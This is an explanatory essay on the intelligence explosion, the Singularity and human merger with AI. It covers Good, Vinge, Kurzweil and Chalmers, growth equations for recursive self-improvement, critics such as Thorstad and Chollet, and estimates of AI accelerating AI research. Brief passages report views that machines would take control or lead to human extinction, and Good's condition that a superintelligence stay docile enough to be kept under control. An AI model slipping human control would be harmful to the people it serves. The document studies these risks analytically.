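# The intelligence explosion and the Singularity argument for merging humans with machines

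## What are the intelligence explosion, the Singularity and human-machine merger?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and compress years of progress into months or less. It is expected to produce superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every intellectual domain. "The Singularity" is a looser name for the same event, or for the upheaval around it, and writers have used it in conflicting senses. Some of them, most notably the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, think people need not be left behind. They expect humans to join their minds to the machines, which is usually called merger.

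These ideas are much older than the technology. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists the remark in a timeline of early arguments. Most later writers start from a mechanism proposed by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German naval codes with Turing during the Second World War.

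### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than its makers and "could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good therefore called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often drop this condition, though Vinge (1993) keeps it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

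In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled in a step of the reasoning that Good left implicit. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as each machine does what it is able to do. The argument assumes that different systems can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and Chalmers grants that someone might deny this.

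The inference implies that machines will keep getting better, but not how fast, since each machine might be only slightly better than the last and take longer to build. Whether the improvements grow or shrink from one machine to the next depends on quantities that the definition doesn't specify.

Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies the term broadly, even where humans still do almost all of the work or the gains soon taper off. Good's explosion begins with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, whereas a system that merely writes useful code for its developers can take part in recursive self-improvement. The loop might produce an explosion or a modest but lasting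 gain in speed.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did. His prediction about its design was more accurate. He expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are based on artificial neural networks. In his scenario, people stay as they are, and their safety depends on the machine's docility. He seems to have become less confident about that later, since according to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he wrote in 1998 that he suspected such a machine would lead to human extinction.

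### Vinge's prediction and his four routes

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

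Vinge called the event a singularity because he thought existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He compared it with the rise of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such experiments even faster would differ from us roughly as much as we differ from the lower animals. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical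 riches.

He listed four ways in which that intelligence might arise:

- Computers might "wake up" and become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might do so together with the people who use them.
- The link between a person and a computer might become so intimate that one could fairly call the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

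Only the awakened computer leaves humans out altogether. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and he suspected that it was an easier route than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. He defined amplification broadly, writing that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments to see what the two could do together.

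In 1993, Vinge was already considering the idea that humans might themselves become the superior minds. He hoped this would be the safer path but admitted that he could not show it. One of his early readers objected that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also noted that humans have evolved a habit of deadly competition, which a mind built from scratch might lack.

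Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of thought. If not, then more thinking of the same kind, however much of it there is, need not amount to superintelligence.

### How Kurzweil changed the word

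*The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the term its most popular meaning. It describes the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. Kurzweil also calls it "the culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology". He thus treats the merger as the Singularity itself, while Vinge's essay presents it as one of four possibilities and Good's passage doesn't mention it. Kurzweil later put the date at about 2045 and the gain in "effective intelligence", which counts machine computation as part of human thinking power, at a billionfold or a millionfold.

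Kurzweil kept the machine feedback loop. He expects machine intelligence to improve itself in a cycle that "unaided human intelligence will not be able to follow", but he also expects machines in the brain to aid human intelligence. In his view, computerised implants have already brought some machine intelligence into the brain, and billions of nanobots, robots a few millionths of a metre across, will later work in its capillaries. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay roughly fixed while the machine part kept doubling, so most of the person's thinking would eventually happen in the machine part. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil calls this a "merger of man and machine" after which no distinction between the two remains.

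Kurzweil gives two different assurances here. The first is that devices will physically connect living people to machine intelligence. The second is about classification. He writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will descend from our civilisation and from biological designs. This classification could hold even if no living person were connected to anything, in which case "human" intelligence would have soared while every person now alive had fallen behind. Kurzweil concedes that those who decline enhancement will fall behind. He expects the superior minds to look after them as devoted servants, using a trivial part of their power, and in the dialogue that closes the chapter a woman from 2004 complains that this would make her a "revered pet".

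In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, separated three schools of thought about the Singularity: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, matches them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The schools do not fit together well. Kurzweil predicts dates by extending smooth curves past the arrival of superhuman minds, the point at which Vinge expected all such models to fail.

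Chalmers instead sorts the uses of "Singularity" by strictness. The loosest covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The strictest, borrowed from mathematics, requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity at a definite time. If machines took two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, they would complete an infinite number of doublings within four years. Physics rules that out in practice, and Kurzweil himself says that growth will stay finite. Chalmers settles on a middle sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion.

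AI executives now commonly use "singularity" in the loose sense. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but described the change as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. Someone with Good's view and someone with Altman's could use the same word and disagree about almost everything it implies.

### Three claims that often travel together

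Much of the confusion comes from treating three separate predictions as one: that AI will surpass humans, that it will do so abruptly, and that humans can merge with it.

AI could surpass humans gradually. Chalmers's version of the argument allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and it still ends in superintelligence. A sudden burst of progress could also stall before reaching superintelligence. Rapid development is therefore weak evidence about how capable AI will eventually become.

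The claim that humans can merge with machines is independent of the claims that there will be an intelligence explosion or a Singularity. Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for people in a world of superior machines: extinction, isolation from the machines, life among them as inferiors, or integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. Good's argument does not address which of these would follow. Chalmers prefers integration, largely because he finds the alternatives unattractive, but that is not evidence that integration is feasible. Test scores, however high, do not settle whether it is feasible either, because they measure what machines can do alone. Whether humans can share that ability is partly a question for neuroscience and medicine.

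If AI improves slowly, surgeons and engineers have time to develop ways of joining people to it. An abrupt intelligence explosion would leave them the least time, even though the motive for merging would then be strongest.

### Three degrees of merger

Merger, in the broad sense, is any lasting union of a human mind with AI. Such unions differ greatly in what they require and what they could achieve.

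The loosest form of merger is constant reliance on an external assistant. A lawyer, for example, might have an AI system search the case law, draft and check arguments, and remember every client's affairs, and might no longer work without it. This is Vinge's example of a scholar at a workstation, with a far better workstation. The lawyer's brain is unaltered, and all information passes through eyes, ears, voice and fingers. The lawyer loses the added ability if the service fails. Vast numbers of people already rely on some version of this.

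An implant goes further by connecting directly to the brain. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. For example, an array of electrodes can let a paralysed person move a cursor by trying to move a hand. This restores a lost ability, whereas merger in Kurzweil's sense requires enhancement, which raises a healthy person above their normal level. In 1993, Vinge thought that even a slow link would be of great use to stroke patients, but that adding a fast new channel to the ones the brain already has would be vastly harder.

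In the most extreme form of merger, a computer replaces the brain. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its mental life. Chalmers describes one procedure in which technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In another, tiny devices learn to imitate single neurons and replace them one at a time until no biological tissue is involved in thinking. No one has done either to a human being, and philosophers dispute whether the person would survive. Yet Chalmers suspects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will in the long run have to give up their biological core entirely.

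A statement about merger can be true for one of these degrees and false for another. "We are already merging with AI" is defensible if it refers to the lawyer's assistant. The promise that people will think as fast as their machines may depend on something close to emulation, and the success of assistants gives little reason to believe it.

### The argument for merging

Advocates of merger want to prevent human obsolescence, in which humans are no longer needed for work, decisions or the survival of civilisation. They argue that AI will come to exceed human intelligence in every field, perhaps very quickly, and that people who stay as they are will then become obsolete. In their view, a person who merges with AI acquires its growing intelligence as their own. They conclude that merging with machines is the only way humans can remain capable and in charge.

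## How could AI that improves AI set off an explosion?

Good's argument leaves open how fast machines that design better machines would improve. Economists and computer scientists try to estimate the pace by treating AI research as an industry whose product can do AI research.

### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. The paper, whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrates on software because a company can run a better program almost immediately on chips it already owns.

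Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, and these researchers find a way to do the same work with half the computation. The same chips can now run 20,000. If the next halving takes the same total effort as the last one, the doubled workforce will find it in half the time, so progress will speed up. If it takes three times the effort, the doubled workforce will need 50% longer than before, so progress will slow down even though AI is still improving AI.

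Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's chips could already do the work of at least millions of top researchers, if an expert-level AI system costs about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Older technologies also had feedback loops. Better chips, for example, ran better software for designing chips, but people still did most of the design work. AI systems are taking over a growing share of AI research itself, so each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process.

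### The standard growth model

Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces economic growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In most AI versions it stands for algorithmic efficiency: when A doubles, the same work takes half the computation.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A improves.
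- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many make discoveries twice as fast. Below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. At λ = 0.6, doubling the workforce speeds up discovery by only about 52%.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or the fishing-out effect. At β = 0.4, a workforce of fixed size sees its percentage rate of progress fall by about a quarter each time A doubles.

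In Jones's model, progress keeps slowing if the number of human researchers stays fixed. The economy grows at a steady rate only because the population grows.

AI changes the equation because software can supply the labour. If C is the computing power available for research, the amount of AI labour is C multiplied by A, since more efficient software runs more researchers on the same chips. Ord sets out the substitution, and notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had made the same move decades earlier. Putting L = C × A into Jones's equation gives:

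dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Higher efficiency adds workers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the rate through β. If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates without any new chips or staff. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential, and if β is larger, growth slows.

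Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues, like most economists who write about AI, use it for the ratio λ/β. This ratio, known as the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. Their values otherwise differ, so comparing r across papers can be badly misleading. Estimates of the ratio for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

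The model counts workers but doesn't measure how clever they are. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the model therefore awkwardly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Vinge's doubt about the very fast dog is similar. Ord accepts that the equation describes an explosion of labour, but treats it as something like a lower bound because the AI workforce could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

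### A worked example

Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4, and suppose that efficiency, A, takes six months to double the first time. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 87% as long. The doublings take 6 months, 5.2 months, 4.5 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings take a total of 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, at which point A becomes infinite in the model.

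With the two values reversed, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4: length (months) | Total so far (months) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6: length (months) | Total so far (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2nd | 4 times | 5.2 | 11 | 6.9 | 13 |
| 5th | 32 times | 3.4 | 23 | 10.4 | 40 |
| 10th | about 1,000 times | 1.7 | 35 | 20.9 | 121 |
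| 20th | about 1 million times | 0.4 | 43 | 83.6 | 605 |

In the second case, efficiency never stops rising, but a millionfold gain takes fifty years instead of three and a half. For the first year or so, the two cases are hard to tell apart by the pace of progress alone.

The difference between λ and β, not their ratio, determines how quickly the doublings shorten. In the accelerating case, λ/β is 1.5. Setting λ to 0.3 and β to 0.2 gives the same ratio, but each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about 90 months.

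Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite on the date a model predicts. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a famous model from 1960 in which continued hyperbolic growth, the kind in the first case above, would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. Population did grow in roughly that way for much of the twentieth century. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord takes the infinite point as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that date. The model may still describe much of the growth before then.

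### Growth without infinity

In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this is partly an artifact of the formula, which raises A to a fixed power. Suppose instead that improvement is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, which might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their total number grew. A would then grow ever faster, as an exponential of an exponential, but remain finite at every date. Ord concedes that such formulas cover a narrow range, and that any extra difficulty in finding ideas could push growth out of it.

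His more important result concerns delay. In the equation, every gain feeds back into research instantly, but real gains arrive in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The howl builds up in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. In AI research the steps may last months or years. He calls the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build the "generation time".

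An AI system might start with a score of 10 on some measure of capability and build a successor every three months whose score is the square of its own. After one year the score would be 10^16, and it would grow far more in the next year, but it would always be finite because only four rounds fit into a year. A second system might add only one point per round but finish each round in half the time of the one before. If its first round took three months, it would complete infinitely many rounds in six months, and its score would pass every finite number.

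Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinite, only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite period. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed limit, but they can be small, and can even shrink from round to round. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly because their sum has no limit, and larger gains can't make up for that.

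It seems very unlikely that developers could cut the generation time to zero. Tools built around a fixed model may improve within seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model changes, and training a new model takes months. If the generation time stopped falling while each round still multiplied capability by a constant factor, growth would become a steady exponential, much faster than the one human researchers had sustained. Ord therefore sketches an explosion in four phases: progress at human speed, acceleration while machines shorten the generation time, a fast but steady exponential, and finally a plateau.

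In the worked example, the simple equation would start to become less realistic around the sixth doubling. That doubling takes three months, about as long as one of today's long training runs, and ends a little over two years from the start, with efficiency 64 times higher. Further acceleration would require shorter rounds or more than one doubling per round. The number of doublings per round could keep rising for a while, but efficiency could not reach infinity this way.

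Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if this number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1. More computing power or staff can speed up progress without changing the number, but they can't make amplification arbitrarily fast. At a reproduction number of 2, for example, a gain can at most double each round. The number can also fall back below 1 as the easier research runs out, which would end the amplification. But when laboratories learn from one another, the network as a whole can pass the threshold even if no single laboratory does.

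### What could slow the loop

The growth model already includes diminishing returns, as λ and β, and they are a serious obstacle to an explosion. Thorstad cites a study of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry sustained the doublings by using much more labour and capital. In drug development, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved medicines in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

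The remaining frictions come from inputs that the simple equation leaves out. How much they matter depends on whether those inputs are complements to AI labour. Inputs are complements when plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. Inputs are substitutes when more of one can replace the other, as gas can replace electricity for heating. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A value of 0 means that the inputs work only in fixed proportions, values below 1 indicate complements, and values above 1 indicate substitutes.

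Computing power for experiments may be such a complement. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers without the computing power to run tests could be of little use. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this obstacle by themselves. A method that halves the computing power an experiment needs also allows a training run that is effectively twice as large, so experiments would have to grow too. If small experiments predict what will work at large scale, the obstacle mostly disappears. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but nobody knows at how large a scale these predictions will hold.

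Data could also run short. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly avoided this shortage in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Researchers can also test many ideas in AI quickly, but in biology they may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

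Some research tasks may resist automation. Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α (alpha) and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output then cannot exceed

L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is now the number of human researchers and output is measured in researcher-equivalents. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the work. If the tasks combine only in fixed proportions, so that σ is 0, people can crowd into the remaining tenth and research can go at most ten times as fast. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is a hundred times, because an abundance of automated work partly compensates for the scarce human part. A modest change in σ thus matters enormously, and economists have only a rough idea of its value.

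This ceiling rises as AI learns more of the tasks, so an explosion need not wait until AI can do all of them. Tadepalli derives two conditions that must hold together. Let η (eta) be the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% advance in AI technology as a whole, and μ (mu) the percentage by which the same advance shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if

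λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

When η is 1, the first condition is again that λ must exceed β. If it fails, AI may keep learning new tasks, but a fixed stock of chips is spread ever more thinly across them. If the second condition fails, AI labour becomes abundant, but progress is held up by the work that humans still have to do. On Tadepalli's estimates, efficiency is more likely to be the limiting factor.

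A training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between one generation of AI and the next. Developers can partly get around this limit by improving a model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given capability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time such measures could save.

### The objections of Chollet and Thorstad

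François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body and environment, so no machine could simply have more of it in general. He also thought that most human ability resides in civilisation's books, tools and institutions, and that a brain can't redesign itself alone. In his view, science already improves itself, because its discoveries produce better instruments and methods, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace despite ever more effort.

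The models above avoid part of this criticism. They require AI that is good at AI research, which can be a specialised skill. They also don't require a solitary mind. Burtsev's loop includes human staff, laboratories and computing centres, which is closer to Chollet's picture of a civilisation improving itself. The comparison with science is harder to answer. One difference is that, unlike a discovery in chemistry, an efficiency gain in AI produces more researchers for its own field. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues reckon that at full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce that much within months or years. Whether this outweighs the friction Chollet describes depends on the same unknown quantities as before.

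Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He denies that anyone has given good reason to expect the growth that is supposed to follow. The hypothesis that he attacks is demanding: intelligence must grow at an accelerating rate until machines exceed people by several orders of magnitude. He offers five reasons for doubt:

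- So extraordinary a claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest stay as they are, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that a circuit can withstand.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

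Thorstad also finds little support in the best-known philosophical defences. Chalmers argued that a small gain in designers' abilities can produce a large gain in what they design, and cited the gap between Turing and an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very early days of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described a takeoff in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom suggested, for example, that engineers might quickly improve the first computer emulation of a brain. Thorstad agrees that they might, but sees no reason to think such early gains would last.

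Thorstad is right that AI researchers would face harder problems just as human researchers do, because the difficulty lies in the problems. But the growth models already include that difficulty as β, and acceleration depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to overcome it. Moore's law supports both sides of the argument, since ideas became much harder to find, but chips still improved at a steady exponential rate because research effort grew. The AI loop would generate that extra effort by itself. However, the models can't show that λ and β would keep their values through a thousandfold or millionfold improvement. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that returns measured over a limited period give some evidence about an explosion but can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

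Whether performance gains count as linear or exponential can depend on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so steady gains in a program's rating are exponential gains in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad could fairly answer that the choice of scale can also exaggerate progress. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. His objection is strong against claims that treat computing power as intelligence, but weaker against a model that only counts how much research a given set of chips can do.

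Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and a co-author defend the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version from a weak one, and consider the weak version much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. The distinction seems sound. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. That would satisfy none of Thorstad's conditions for a singularity, but it would be enough to overwhelm a hospital regulator or a legislature.

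An online discussion of their paper focused on whether copies of an AI system count as extra researchers. Davidson's co-author argued that copies of one gifted engineer, "Ava", could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept less and less able ones. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science thrives on disagreement between different people. Both effects are plausible. Shared blind spots are a reason to expect a low λ for AI labour, especially in very large numbers, and estimates based on human researchers may miss this effect.

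### Software, chips and the whole economy

A software-driven explosion holds the stock of chips fixed, but progress could also speed itself up through hardware. AI systems would design better chips, or better ways of making them, and the new chips would run more and faster AI. In Solomonoff's 1985 model, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the digital engineers, which halves the time to the next doubling. Manufacturing is harder to speed up, because new chips require mines, machine tools and power supplies. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades.

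*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a still wider loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This can mean a country's total output or a single company's revenue. In the paper's model, the strengths of the separate loops add up, and acceleration sustains itself once the total passes 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out alone, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1.

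An explosion could therefore occur even if software progress were too weak to sustain one. It would take longer, because the economic feedback loops are slower, and it would be harder to hide. People could also obstruct it by opposing the construction of data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

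### Narrow and broad acceleration

The software loop doesn't require AI to become better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI might improve quickly in programming, mathematics and algorithm design, where a computer can check the results, but at an ordinary pace in work where success is slow or difficult to judge. Narrow progress could also spill over into other areas. For example, an AI system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a much better way of learning, which could speed up progress everywhere.

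Even within AI research, the gains may be uneven. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would surge and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think AI will very likely help some parts of the work much more than others.

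A narrow acceleration matters for the argument for merging, which rests on the premise that AI will surpass people in every field. It would end human leadership in AI research first and might leave much other work untouched for years. The technology for merging might also lag behind. Chan and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that AI could speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. But an implant has to work in living tissue, and software could go through many generations while the implant's makers wait to see how patients fare in one clinical trial.

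## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them, and they almost certainly speed some of it up. It is harder to tell whether this feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without extra staff or chips. The most direct public estimate, from September 2026, suggests it is not, but that estimate rests on limited data.

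### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

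The threshold comes from following a small improvement once around the loop. Cunningham and colleagues treat a 1% gain in AI efficiency as equivalent to 1% more computing power for training, which on past evidence raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that increase adds about 1% to research effort. The resulting gain in efficiency depends on r, the return on research effort in the growth model. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the computing power for experiments, so the calculation sets r at 1, meaning that 1% more effort yields another 1% of efficiency. The loop therefore reproduces the original improvement at 15% per point and enlarges it at any higher value.

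To estimate the actual value, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. Studies from around that time found no clear gain from AI help with engineering, and one influential study found a loss. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

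Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research, so the true average may be well below 9%. But they expect the value of each extra point to be rising, which an average doesn't show. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The threshold could easily be lower or higher. Published estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from less than threefold to tenfold, depending on the method and on which kinds of improvement they count. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort still grows threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below the 9% estimate. But total research effort may have been growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the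 share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

AI companies hold most of the data that could narrow estimates of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much the companies spend on running AI systems for their own research, and little reliable information on the computing power used to train models since 2024. The ideal evidence would be a randomised trial in which some teams work with a more capable model than others. They also suggest a much cheaper survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

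### What full automation might do

The 15% test describes today's mixture of people and machines, while r bears on what would happen if AI did all the research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the history of AI software. They compared the growth of software efficiency with the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error).

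Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, fully automated research would accelerate. But the 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the model is right, are wide, ranging from about 0.4 at the lowest to 3.2 at the highest. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

To estimate how fast research would accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged these values across the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

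The λ in this calculation looks too high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, but researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which should keep λ at or below 1. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

Ho and Whitfill criticize the data because counting papers within one field misses ideas that come from another. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a design that came largely from computer vision. They therefore tried a second method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Their inputs imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold, but this method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from academic research.

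Limited computing power is a bigger problem. In the past, researchers could run more experiments every year, but a software-driven explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the input to AI research. In a standard model where extra labour can partly make up for missing chips, this cuts r to a third of its measured value, from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

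Other corrections would raise r. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better ways for it to use tools. Like the growth model, they also ignore differences in researchers' talent. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and that the size of r remains open, which seems fair given how uncertain the estimates are.

### Can AI researchers make up for scarce experiments?

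*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how far research labour can replace computing power at leading AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing power per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of this response.

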